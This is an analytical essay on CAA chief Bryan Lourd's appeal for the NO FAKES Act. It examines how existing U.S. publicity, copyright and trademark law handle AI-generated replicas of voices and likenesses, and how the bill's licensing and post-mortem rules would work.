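# Bryan Lourd's appeal to Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act

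## Lourd's appeal and the law as it stands

Bryan Lourd is the chief executive of Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a large Hollywood talent agency that represents actors, musicians and other performers. In a New York Times opinion essay published on 21 November 2026, he called on Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act. The bill would give every individual the right to decide whether others may publish realistic computer-made copies of his or her voice or appearance. Lourd added that Congress could set this rule by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *CAA CEO urges Congress to pass law against deepfakes*, which relays a report in Variety.

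The bill's full title is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines its central term, *digital replica*, as a new, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular individual's voice or visual likeness. The individual must either not have performed in the recording, image or film, or have given a performance whose fundamental character was materially altered. A stage impressionist's voice is not a digital replica because it is not computer-generated, and a crude cartoon is not realistic enough to be one.

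The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On 24 June it sent an amended version (the reported text) to the full Senate, and BillTrack50 lists placement on the calendar as the last action. Congress returned from Thanksgiving for the final three weeks of work of the 119th Congress, according to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026). A bill that has not passed before that Congress ends has to start again.

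### The argument of the essay

According to TheWrap's summary of the essay, Lourd treats the dispute as being about whether individuals should have a say in how AI uses their identities, not whether Hollywood should embrace the technology. "Hollywood is not afraid of new technology," he writes, and he points to artists who already choose to license their work and likenesses to AI companies.

Those deals help his case by showing that AI companies can ask for consent and still do business. But the parties signed them without any federal statute on replicas, so a sceptic can fairly ask what a statute would add for performers who already have agents and lawyers. The better argument for the bill is that it would protect people outside such deals, whose voice or face others copy without permission.

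Lourd's examples are all at least partly commercial: a dental advertisement with a younger, AI-generated Tom Hanks, an advertisement for erectile dysfunction supplements that used a content creator's likeness, and commercial voice clones that companies built from recordings voice actors had made for research. The bill would also cover replicas that nobody makes money from, so these examples illustrate only part of what Congress would be regulating.

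Lourd proposes a framework of control, consent and compensation. People could authorize or refuse the use of their digital likenesses, and companies would have to negotiate and pay for the commercial uses that people allow. The reported text supports control and consent more directly than compensation. A licence from a living adult would need to be in writing, signed by that person and describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, but no provision sets a fee or requires one. Payment would depend on bargaining, so an actor whom advertisers want could refuse until they offer enough, while an unknown person might get little or nothing for signing.

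Lourd argues that Congress does not need to invent an entirely new legal framework. In his view, copyright, contract and licensing already supply the principles. Lawmakers have extended copyright before, as photography, motion pictures and sound recordings came along. He thinks the law still lacks a consistent federal standard.

CAA has money at stake, and Lourd does not hide it. He told readers that he was writing as the head of an agency that helps clients license their likenesses and performances, including to AI companies, and regularly negotiates such deals. CAA earns commissions on what its clients make, as FutureParty pointed out, so it also earns money when they license their likenesses.

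CAA had already acted on AI before the essay. *How the NO FAKES Act is a Bipartisan Challenge To AI*, by the lawyer Douglas Mirell, lists the agency among the endorsers of the 2024 version of the bill. In October 2025 CAA hired outside lobbyists in Washington for the first time, according to Semafor's *Talent giant CAA taps lobbyists on Hollywood AI issues* (2025). *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (Ray, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency publicly pressed Meta to protect people's likenesses better, after criticism of Meta's image generator, Muse.

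None of this makes the argument wrong, but it does bear on the choice of remedy. Congress could forbid deceptive or degrading replicas without turning a person's likeness into something to license, and an agency that depends on commissions has reason to prefer a right that can be licensed. However, the U.S. Copyright Office, which has no clients, had already reached a similar view. Its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) recommends a federal right that individuals could license but not sign away outright. The Office had received about a thousand comments, more than 90 percent of them from individuals, and most favoured a new federal law.

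### What the law protects now

No federal statute deals solely with the use of a person's image, likeness or voice. The closest equivalent is the *right of publicity*, a state-law right to control certain uses, mainly commercial, of one's name, image or voice. It grew out of the right of privacy, which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed in an 1890 article as a right "to be let alone". The right of privacy suited celebrities poorly, since most were happy to appear in public and objected only when others took the profit. In 1953 a federal appeals court coined the term "right of publicity" in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum*, holding that a person can grant someone the exclusive privilege of publishing his picture.

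Most states now recognize the right, through a statute, court decisions or both. As of July 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office listed Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina among the states with neither, and the law in Colorado, Delaware and Oregon was unclear. The right's scope varies widely. Under California law, a federal appeals court allowed the game-show presenter Vanna White to sue Samsung over a robot in a long gown that turned letters on a set like hers, although the company had used neither her name nor her image. Indiana protects gestures and mannerisms. Arizona's statute covers only soldiers, and Texas's covers only people who have died. In 27 states, the right continues after death. It lasts 20 years in Virginia, 100 years in Indiana, and in Tennessee for as long as someone keeps using it commercially.

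The most important limit for digital replicas is that many of these laws cover only commercial uses, such as advertising, endorsements and merchandise. They may not cover a fake video that a classmate posts out of malice. Some states also exempt whole classes of expressive work, such as films and songs. Ohio exempts audiovisual and musical works in any medium, so a singer there could have no claim over a song that uses a clone of their voice. Ohio also protects only people who live or have lived in the state, while Washington protects people wherever they live.

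Privacy law fills some of the gap. In most states a person can sue over *false light*, which means publicity that misrepresents someone in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The Copyright Office thought this claim well suited to pornographic deepfakes. But a replica that is merely untrue would usually not be offensive enough, and New York, Texas, Florida and several other states do not recognize the claim. The Office concluded that state laws were "both inconsistent and insufficient in various respects", as quoted in The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. This gives good support to Lourd's view that a national rule is needed.

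His claim about copyright is less well supported. Copyright gives the owners of original works, including photographs, films and sound recordings, the exclusive right to copy them and to make new works based on them. If someone pastes an actor's face into an existing film, the film's owner, usually a studio, may have a copyright claim. The actor has one only if he or she owns the copyright. Copyright does not cover a person's face or voice. A federal appeals court wrote that "[a] voice is not copyrightable" in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a case about a commercial in which another singer imitated Bette Midler.

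In April 2023, the song "Heart on My Sleeve" drew more than fifteen million views on social media with AI-generated vocals imitating Drake and The Weeknd, neither of whom knew of it before its release. Imitating their voices was not by itself copyright infringement, but the song's maker might have infringed copyright by copying existing recordings to build the vocals.

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, offers another route. It makes a business liable for using a name, symbol or device in commerce in a way likely to confuse people about whether someone is connected with its goods or approves of them. When that person is a performer, lawyers call this *false endorsement*, and plaintiffs have won such cases against advertisers that used lookalikes and soundalikes. Using a replica in an advertisement closely resembles those cases. But the claim depends on confusion.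 Most private individuals have a weak case because shoppers who do not recognize a face are unlikely to take it for a celebrity's approval, and a replica with a prominent AI label may confuse nobody. Under the reported text, liability would depend on whether the person had authorized the use, and a disclaimer would be no defence.

Some performers are trying to stretch trademark law further. On 11 June 2026, Lionel Richie applied to register four sound marks of his voice performing signature lines, including "Hello, is it me you're looking for?", according to Mondaq's *Trademark Law Alert -- Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals Against AI-Generated Fakes*. He will have to show the Patent and Trademark Office that listeners associate the snippets with the source of a product, and don't just recognize them as famous lyrics. Even if he succeeds, the registrations would cover only those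 lines, not anything else a clone of his voice might sing.

A victim with a good claim may struggle to sue the person who posted a replica, who is often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The platform is easy to find, but Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress enacted in 1996, bars most claims that would treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Section 230 has an exception for laws "pertaining to intellectual property". A film studio can therefore sue a video site over users' uploads, under the conditions that copyright law sets, but a person defamed by a user generally cannot sue the site.

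Courts disagree about which side of that line the right of publicity falls on. The federal appeals court for California and other western states confined the exception to federal intellectual property law in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), but the appeals court in Philadelphia applied it to a television presenter's claim under Pennsylvania's publicity statute in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). The reported text would end the uncertainty for claims under the new federal right, because it classes the measure as a law pertaining to intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230. Mirell called the ramifications of that label "profound". Platforms would lose their usual defence against these claims and would have to rely on the bill's own *safe harbor*, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions.

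### How much of the framework would be new

Lourd's claim that Congress can work with existing principles seems odd given the bill he supports. The reported text would create a *digital replication right*, the right to authorize the use of digital replicas of oneself, and classes it as "a property right". A living person could license it but not transfer it. Heirs could inherit it, and it could last up to 70 years after death. Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*, a legal summary of the bill, describes it as "a new federal intellectual property right", which seems accurate.

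Lourd is correct if he means that Congress can assemble the law largely from parts that judges and companies already know. The bill's procedure for removing replicas comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 statute under which copyright owners can have infringing uploads removed without going to court first. Licences are also familiar, and state courts and legislatures have worked for decades with the idea that a person's identity has a commercial value that others should not take for free.

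The historical comparison is weaker. Congress brought photographs under copyright in 1865, motion pictures in 1912 and sound recordings in 1971. Each was a new kind of work that a person had made, but people do not author their own faces. The standard reason for copyright, that it encourages people to create things that benefit the public, hardly applies to a right that everyone would hold from birth. The case for a digital replication right has to rest on other grounds, such as dignity, livelihood or the prevention of fraud. The limits of copyright do not carry over automatically either. Fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for criticism, teaching and similar purposes, developed for works, and the drafters of this bill wrote a separate list of permitted uses.

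Contract law is not enough either, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. It may help a voice actor whose client broke the terms of a recording agreement, but not Tom Hanks against an advertiser he has never dealt with. The bill is meant to close this gap with a property right, which holds against strangers. The new part of the framework thus provides most of the protection, and Lourd's essay would have been more candid if he had defended it as new.

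The reported text would only partly meet Lourd's call for a consistent standard. It would preserve any claim over a digital replica that already existed under state law on 2 January 2025, so older state rules, which differ from one another, would continue alongside the federal one. The U.S. Copyright Office had recommended a similar arrangement, in which federal law would set minimum protections and states could add to them. People in Alaska or Kansas would gain a right they may now lack, but a company that publishes nationwide would still have to check each state's law.

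## The cases Lourd cites and what existing law could do

Lourd's three examples raise different legal problems. Tom Hanks already had strong claims against whoever used his face in an ad, and the content creator probably had some too. The voice actors had a harder case because federal law does not protect a voice as such. Their best claims came from the law of the state where they lived and worked.

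### The Tom Hanks advertisement

In October 2023 Hanks warned his Instagram followers about a video in which an AI version of him promoted a dental plan. He said he had "nothing to do with" it, The Hill reported. Gayle King, a CBS television presenter, issued a similar warning about a manipulated video that seemed to show her advertising a weight-loss secret.

Lourd doubts that Hanks would have agreed to the dental advertisement, but thinks he should have had the choice, according to UA.News. In principle, California law already gave him that choice. Under the state's publicity statute, anyone who knowingly uses another person's voice, photograph or likeness in advertising without prior consent is liable for the damage. Hanks could also have sued for false endorsement under the Lanham Act. Few people would have a better claim, since most viewers recognize him and some might well believe he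 was recommending the dental plan.

The Motion Picture Association (2024), which represents Disney, Netflix and other large studios, cited this advertisement in a statement dated 2 February 2024 to a House subcommittee. It argued that Congress did not need to act on fake endorsements because they were "clearly prohibited by existing law". It reasoned that state publicity laws typically apply whatever the technology, so an advertiser who generates a face with AI is as liable as one who prints a photograph.

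The studios had an interest in a narrow law because they make films about real people, and a broad right could get in their way. Their argument about advertisements is still mostly sound, although the Association overstated it a little by claiming that people could sue in virtually every state. At least four states had not established the right. The Association also accepted that Congress might need to legislate against replicas that take the place of a performer's work, and gave the imitation Drake song "Heart on My Sleeve" as an example.

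Hanks had no one to sue. A plaintiff who does not know the advertiser's name can file against a "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena to the platform, but the account records may lead to a false name or a company abroad. Section 230 would be an obstacle to suing the platform instead, at least in California.

New fakes also keep appearing. In August 2024 Hanks warned his followers again, about advertisements that used his name and voice to sell "miracle cures and wonder drugs", according to Brice's *As Tom Hanks warns fans of deepfaked ‘wonder drugs’ ads* (2024). A judgment against the dental advertiser would not have prevented these unless the same people were behind both. Jennifer Aniston and Selena Gomez have had the same trouble, and the title of LAist's *Proliferation of AI deep fakes has Hollywood agents engaged in whack-a-mole* suggests that agents and lawyers spend their time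 dealing with one fake after another.

### The content creator

Lourd's second example is probably Michel Janse, a lifestyle influencer whose case matches his description. In March 2024 the Washington Post reported that a YouTube advertisement for erectile dysfunction supplements showed her in her own bedroom, describing the sexual problems of a nonexistent partner.

State publicity law would generally treat the supplement seller much like the dental advertiser. False endorsement is less certain, but Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in his *Opinion and Order* on the voice actors' case, explained that a level of public recognition short of celebrity can be enough. An influencer could therefore have a claim if the advertisement reached her followers, and a much weaker one if it reached only strangers. In states that recognize false light, she could also argue that a reasonable person would find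 the invented confession highly offensive, which would be hard for Hanks to argue about an advertisement for a dental plan.

Copyright might help her more than it helps Hanks. Influencers usually film themselves, so they own the copyright in their videos, whereas a studio owns most footage of a film star. If the advertisers reworked one of her videos, she could demand the ad's removal under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act without proving anything about her likeness. She could not do this for a replica generated from scratch.

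Money is a bigger obstacle for her. California's statute, for instance, guarantees a winning plaintiff only $750 if she cannot prove a larger loss or any profits by the defendant. The loser pays the winner's legal fees, but someone must first pay to look for the advertiser, who may never be found.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, already requires platforms to remove some fakes without a lawsuit. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic computer-made ones. Platforms that host user content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. They had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal procedure, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty.

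None of Lourd's examples falls under the Act, which covers visual depictions of nudity or sexually explicit conduct. The dental advertisement showed neither, and the supplement advertisement, though about sex, showed a clothed woman talking about erections. The Act doesn't cover voice clones because they aren't visual.

### The voice actors and Lovo

The third example matches a lawsuit that the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage brought in May 2024 against Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, that sold AI voice-overs by subscription. Lovo had found both on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers.

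According to their complaint, whose facts Oetken had to presume true at that stage, an anonymous client hired Lehrman in May 2020 and assured him the recordings were for internal, academic research only. Lehrman asked for a guarantee, got one, and earned $1,200. In October 2019, another client told Sage that she would read test scripts for radio advertisements, which nobody outside the company would hear, and she earned $400. Lovo's lawyers later identified the first client as a Lovo employee, and the actors allege that the second was one of its founders. Lourd's description of recordings made for research fits Lehrman's recordings but not Sage's.

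In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast episode whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. The producers had made the narration with a Lovo subscription. Lovo was offering a clone of his voice as "Kyle Snow" and one of hers as "Sally Coleman". When the actors' lawyers complained, the company replied that it had permission, that sales of both voices were negligible and that it had removed them anyway. The actors dispute this. They say both voices stayed available, and that customers could easily have used Lehrman's in hundreds of thousands of projects.

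Lovo asked the court to dismiss every claim. On 10 July 2025 Oetken dismissed most of the federal claims but let the most important state claims proceed.

| Claim | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Kept | The Fiverr messages plausibly limited what Lovo could do with the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Kept | It requires written consent to use a living person's voice for advertising or trade |
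| New York consumer protection law | Kept | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it plausibly lacked |
| Copyright in Sage's recording | Kept | Lovo used part of the actual recording to promote itself |
| Copyright, AI training | Dismissed, with leave to amend | The complaint did not explain how training works |
| Copyright, the clones' output | Dismissed | Copyright does not forbid imitating a voice |
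| Lanham Act, false association | Dismissed | The voices served as a product, not as a brand |
| Lanham Act, false advertising | Dismissed | Lovo openly sold the voices as clones |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim and showed no out-of-pocket loss |

Oetken rejected Lovo's argument that trademark law, under the Lanham Act, can never protect a voice. He accepted that a voice can identify where a product comes from, and that the actors did not need to be famous. But the actors' clients were paying for the voices themselves. He compared the dispute to an earlier case in which Babe Ruth's daughters tried to stop a publisher from printing photographs of the baseball player in a calendar. They lost because the photographs were part of the calendar's content and did not indicate who had made it.

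Oetken also worried that, under the actors' theory, an established voice actor could sue a newcomer who sounded similar without having copied anyone. This seems a good reason not to stretch trademark law, but the concern doesn't apply to the NO FAKES Act, because a newcomer's natural voice is not a digital replica.

The main copyright claim failed because the clones produced new speech, and the statute allows a new recording to imitate the sounds of an old one, however closely, as long as it does not copy the recording itself. Oetken was more open to the claim about training. He thought the actors might easily fix it by describing how such systems work, and he did not decide whether fair use would protect Lovo.

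The most useful law for the actors was New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law's older sections did not cover digital replicas of living people, because legislators had later added a provision on replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held, in the actress Lindsay Lohan's unsuccessful 2018 case over a video game character, that a computer-generated image could count as a portrait, so legislators had no need to mention living people again. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait". He also declined to apply the one-year deadline for such claims at that stage, since the actors alleged that Lovo's software kept producing new clips in their voices.

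This ruling partly supports Lourd's appeal. The most important claims depended on New York law, and an actor in a state without a comparable statute might have had little more than a contract claim. If a company had built the clone from recordings it found online, the actor wouldn't have had a contract claim either. But Oetken thought New York's statute was better suited to the problem than copyright or trademark law, so Congress could have copied it instead of creating a property right.

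The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked Oetken to dismiss the training claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. Oetken had scheduled a hearing for 16 June 2026, but on 27 May Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. The filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, as Lovo noted in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken put the case on hold the next day and cancelled all deadlines until further notice, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026).

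Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities figure can hardly include much for the actors, who were suing on behalf of a class. Although Lovo's estimated assets exceed its liabilities, the filings list the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, in which creditors should expect little or nothing, according to the Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy*. That can still change if a trustee finds money. So far, the court has ruled that some of the actors' claims were plausible, but it has not found that Lovo broke the law or awarded damages.

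The halt protects only Lovo, so they could still sue its subscribers. Oetken noted that subscribers could be liable under the Civil Rights Law. But suing them one at a time, perhaps over a single narration each, would rarely be worth the cost.

### Trademarks for voices

Taylor Swift and Matthew McConaughey used similar trademark strategies against AI imitations before Lionel Richie did, according to Mondaq. Richie applied based on his intent to use the marks, so he must show that he is using them in commerce before the Patent and Trademark Office registers them.

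The precedents that Oetken discussed suggest that such registrations will give limited protection. Ruth's daughters had registered their father's name as a trademark for paper goods, and the court held that this gave them no rights over every photograph of him. Elvis Presley's estate did slightly better in a New Jersey case, where the court refused to treat the singer's general likeness as a mark but thought that one image, of Presley in a characteristic jumpsuit holding a microphone, probably was one because he had used it so much in advertising. By the same reasoning, Richie might be able to stop an advertiser from copying his "Hello" line, but little more.

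A trademark can also pass to someone else. The undersea explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society before he died, and the Society later successfully used trademark law against his granddaughter, who wanted to use his name and likeness in her business. Oetken cited this as a reason to limit transferable rights in a person's identity. The NO FAKES Act addresses part of the problem by barring living people from transferring the new right.

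Most people would have nothing to register as a trademark. A content creator or freelance voice actor rarely has a catchphrase that the public associates with a product.

### Missing laws and missing defendants

The Motion Picture Association's claim that existing law is enough was about product endorsements. The Copyright Office, in its 2024 report on digital replicas, called for a federal law that would also cover non-commercial uses, because much of the harm is personal. Both can be right, because they were mostly talking about different replicas and many state publicity laws cover only commercial uses.

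The actors' union SAG-AFTRA went further than the Office's point about non-commercial harm. Its executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told the Senate in a statement that state laws on name, image and likeness "are not directly suited to deal with digital replication". He added that the rules on consent and pay the union had won from the studios covered only film and television productions. His point about the limits of bargaining is fair, but his description of state law is less convincing after the Lovo ruling, in which a judge applied a statute that mentions only "voice" to an AI clone without much difficulty.

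David Attenborough would have been a better example for Lourd, because in his case the law itself falls short, even if everyone knows who made the recording. The British broadcaster said he was "profoundly disturbed" to learn that a clone of his voice had delivered partisan US news bulletins, the Miami Herald reported, citing The Guardian. Dominic Lees, an expert on AI in film and television, thought Attenborough could do very little about it. Many American publicity laws would not cover a fake news bulletin because it does not advertise a product, and someone who admires the bulletin's politics might not find it offensive enough for a false light claim.

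In other cases, existing law can get a plaintiff into court, provided there is a defendant to sue. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 29 October 2026) reported that a California judge had let David Greene, a former public radio presenter, proceed with a suit over an AI voice in Google's NotebookLM. Google had filed a demurrer, an argument that a complaint would fail even if its facts were true. Greene has not won yet, but he got past that stage without a federal replica right.

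Smaller disputes can end in a settlement. In February 2026, a California voice actor and a Texas car-cleaning products company told a federal court that they were very close to settling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actor, Company Request Stay to Settle AI Voice-Over Suit* (2026). Unlike whoever made the Hanks advertisement, the company could be identified and located, and it had a business to protect.

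Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act offers another route. It requires companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint, a mathematical representation of someone's voice. In May 2026, a group of Chicago journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions against Google, Amazon, Apple and other technology companies, alleging that the companies had trained voice models on recordings without asking (Meisel, *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*, 2026). Facebook settled a facial recognition case under the same law for $650 million in 2020. By August 2026, Google and Meta were asking judges to dismiss suits over the use of voices to develop AI (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026).

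These suits concern the data that go into a system, so a plaintiff could in principle win even if no product ever sounded like her. Under the NO FAKES Act, a digital replica has to be readily identifiable as a particular person. The Illinois statute is broader in this respect, but it is the law of a single state, and every plaintiff Meisel names lives there.

The new federal right would make the least difference to people in Hanks's position, because an anonymous advertiser who ignores California's statute and the Lanham Act has little reason to fear a third prohibition. The right also would not have made Lovo solvent. The bill might still help such victims by making subpoenas easier to get, as Mondaq notes, and by letting them ask platforms to remove replicas. But Congress could provide both without creating a property right. The TAKE IT DOWN Act already imposes a removal deadline without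 creating a right that can be licensed.

Good counts of unauthorized replicas are hard to find, and the usual figures cover imposter scams in general. The Federal Trade Commission received more than 800,000 reports of these scams in 2024, with losses of $2.95 billion. The totals include callers who pretended to be from a bank without using AI, and they don't show how many scammers copied a real person's voice or face. Because the figures come from complaints, they also leave out fraud that victims never noticed or reported.

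Surveys cover AI scams directly, but they have problems too. When the security company McAfee questioned about 7,000 adults in seven countries in 2023, 10 percent said an AI voice scam had targeted them, and another 15 percent said it had happened to someone they knew. McAfee sells protection against scams, and people who get a strange call often cannot tell whether the voice was a clone. Even if the figures are roughly right, these scams are already illegal, so the survey is better evidence for stronger enforcement than for a new right.

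## The proposed right and how people would license it

Whether a licensable right would leave people with more control depends on what counts as a digital replica and how much a person can sign away in a single agreement.

### What counts as a digital replica

A digital replica has to meet every condition in the text that the U.S. Senate printed on 24 June 2026. It must be new, computer-generated and part of a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission, so the definition excludes physical objects. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, described a relevant case in an interview with Popp in *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* Two actors from the sitcom *Cheers* sued over robots of their characters in airport bars, and a federal appeals court held that a jury should decide whether the robots looked like them. The actors would have no claim over the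 robots under the NO FAKES Act, however close the resemblance.

The person must look realistic, but the scene need not. This rules out a drawn cartoon, but a lifelike video of a film star riding a dragon could count even though nobody would believe it. Some state laws are narrower than the NO FAKES Act, which does not require that a likeness be deceptive. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, noted that a Pennsylvania criminal statute covers only forged likenesses that would probably deceive a reasonable person.

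The right applies only if people can readily recognize the voice or appearance as a particular individual's. A name or a catchphrase is not enough, nor is a song in a singer's style but in a different voice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends free speech and privacy online, therefore overstated the bill's reach when it wrote in *Tell Congress* that the right would cover a person's "general style".

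It is less clear who must recognize the person. A nurse's colleagues would recognize a replica of her, but strangers would not. If the test were recognition by the general public, most people would have a right they could never use. Another provision suggests the drafters did not intend this. It protects a publisher whose replica resembles someone purely by coincidence, if the person is not publicly known or the voice or likeness has no commercial value. Such a defence would hardly be necessary if the bill already excluded replicas of unknown people. The defence would also help the makers of wholly invented performers, such as the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, if one happened to look like a real but obscure person.

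Under the last condition, if the person did perform or appear in the work, someone must have materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance or appearance. Changing the words in a real interview so that a politician confesses to a crime would surely qualify, but brightening the picture would not.

Other edits are harder to classify. For the 2024 film *Here*, the effects company Metaphysic made Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look decades younger. Although they acted their scenes, a court could still find that such a change altered the fundamental character of their appearance. Both had agreed to it, so no court had to decide. A more worrying example is the video known as "Drunk Pelosi", in which someone slowed down real footage of Representative Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed drunk. Slowed footage may not count as a newly created, computer-generated representation, so the bill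 might not cover a simple edit that harms someone as much as a sophisticated fake.

The definition excludes copying, sampling, remixing and remastering of music and film if the copyright holder authorizes it. The bill would not require a record label to ask the singer before releasing a dance remix of a recording it owns. This would largely preserve the result of *Laws v. Sony Music*, a 2006 case that Rothman discusses, in which a singer objected to the reuse of her recording in a new song. The court held that copyright law allowed the owner to license the reuse and displaced her claim under state publicity law. Copyright law would not displace a new federal right in the same way, but the proposed right would not have helped her because it excludes authorized sampling.

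The exclusion probably would not cover a label that used software to simulate the singer performing a new verse, because that is a new performance.

Mondaq warned that the original bill's definition of a digital replica could cover some basic practices in game development. The Judiciary Committee later excluded material that players generate or customize in a video game from "user uploaded material", a term that helps determine which companies have a platform's duties. The committee did not change the definition of a digital replica, so a studio that puts a lifelike version of a real footballer in a game would still need his permission.

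### Ownership, inheritance and expiry

Nobody, famous or not, would have to register the right or show that they had ever made money from their face. Living people could not sell it, and the committee added that they could not lose it through bankruptcy, a lien or a court order. An actor's creditors, for example, could not take the right to make films with his replica.

An actor could not sell the right but could license it "in whole" and exclusively. During such a licence, the company holding it would control nearly everything an owner controls. The ban on sales still matters because the right would return to the actor when the licence ended.

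The ban ends at death. The right then passes under the person's will, or to the next of kin if there is no will, and the heirs can sell it outright to a company. The reported text does not require them to follow the dead person's wishes. Someone with a good lawyer could leave the right to a trust with instructions to refuse all offers, but most people will not think of it.

For the first ten years after death, the heirs would hold the right automatically. They could then renew it for five years at a time if they showed "active and authorized public use" of the voice or likeness during the two years before each expiry. Within that two-year period, they would also have to file a notice with the Copyright Office that included a statement, under penalty of perjury, about the use. The right could last no more than 70 years after death, so the heirs could renew it at most 12 times.

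The heirs of most successful performers could easily show use. The committee added a rule that a sound recording or audiovisual work counts as use if it is commercially available and the person is readily identifiable in it. An actor's family could therefore rely on a film that is still on sale, even if they don't own it and have never licensed a replica.

The committee also added a registration window for people who died long ago. Under the introduced text, their initial ten years would have run out before the law existed, with no obvious way to renew. Under the reported text, the right holder of someone who died at least ten years before enactment could register within 90 days after the law takes effect by showing public use in the two years before enactment. Right holders of people who died eight or nine years before enactment could use this window or the ordinary renewal procedure.

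| Person | Year of death | What the right holder would have to do | Latest possible end |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Dean | 1955 | Nothing would help, since the 70 years are over | 2025 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 1962 | Register during the window and show recent public use | 2032 |
| A performer who dies in 2030 | 2030 | File between 2038 and 2040, then before every further expiry | 2100 |

The bill would come too late to protect Dean. The new federal right would not stop a film company from using a digital version of him without permission, although an older state law, such as Indiana's, might.

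Monroe's films are still on sale, so whoever holds her rights could easily show public use, but they would have to file quickly. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, it would take effect on 29 June 2027 and the filing window would close on 27 September. The five-year periods also seem to run from the date of death. If so, one of Monroe's would end in August 2027, in the middle of the window, and her right holder might have to file twice within weeks to keep the right until 2032. The bill lets the Copyright Office resolve such ambiguities, but it would need to do so early.

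The family of a performer who dies in 2030 would have nothing to file until 2038. If one film remained available, they could keep renewing the right until 2100. The family of a teacher who dies on the same day would probably lose the right in 2040, because nobody sells recordings of her. They could keep it only by authorizing some public use of her voice or likeness, which a grieving family may not want to do.

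Rothman objected to this inequality in an essay on the 2025 version, *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). She thought the renewal rule would reward families for commercializing the dead, and that estate tax might force some to do so. Heirs could owe tax on a right with a high market value even if they would never license it. The committee's rule about films on sale removes some of the pressure on performers' families, since they can renew without making new deals, but it doesn't address the tax and it widens the gap between performers and everyone else. Giving everyone the same fixed term, as Rothman proposed, would be fairer and would spare the Copyright Office a new register.

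### What a licence would have to contain

An early draft from 2023 put no limits on licences. The bill senators introduced in 2024 set a maximum length for licences and required them to describe the uses. *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate*, from Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, welcomed these changes as "big steps forward" but still found the permitted licences too broad. The reported text keeps these limits and tightens the rule on signatures.

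| | Living adult | Living minor | Deceased person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 10 years | 5 years, and never past the 18th birthday | No separate limit |
| Who signs | The adult | The minor or an authorized representative | The right holder or an authorized representative |
| Description of uses | Reasonably specific | Reasonably specific | Reasonably specific |
| Court approval | No | Yes | No |

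All of these licences must be in writing. The voice actors who sued Lovo based their contract claim on Fiverr messages. Under the reported text, Lovo would have needed a signed agreement that described the voice clones it meant to sell.

A licence that runs too long would be valid "only to the extent" that it stays within the limit, so a court would cut a 30-year licence from a living adult to ten years rather than void it. The parties could then agree on another ten. *NO FAKES Act section by section* (2024), a summary of the 2024 bill, confirms that they could renew, and nothing in the reported text forbids it. No provision deals with clauses that commit someone to renew in advance, and the limit would have little effect if courts enforced them.

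The committee's most useful change to the licence terms was to require living adults to sign for themselves. The introduced text had let an "authorized representative" sign for them. Rothman had called this "a chilling possibility" in The Regulatory Review, because a manager could license someone's replica without telling them. She was especially concerned about young athletes, singers and models, many of whom have signed sweeping management contracts.

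Under this rule, CAA's agents could still find an advertiser, negotiate the fee and recommend the deal, but the client would have to sign it personally. Agents could continue to sign for estates if the heirs authorized them. However, nobody could sign for an adult who has lost the capacity to do so. For example, a family could not license the voice of a singer with advanced dementia, even to finish an album she had begun.

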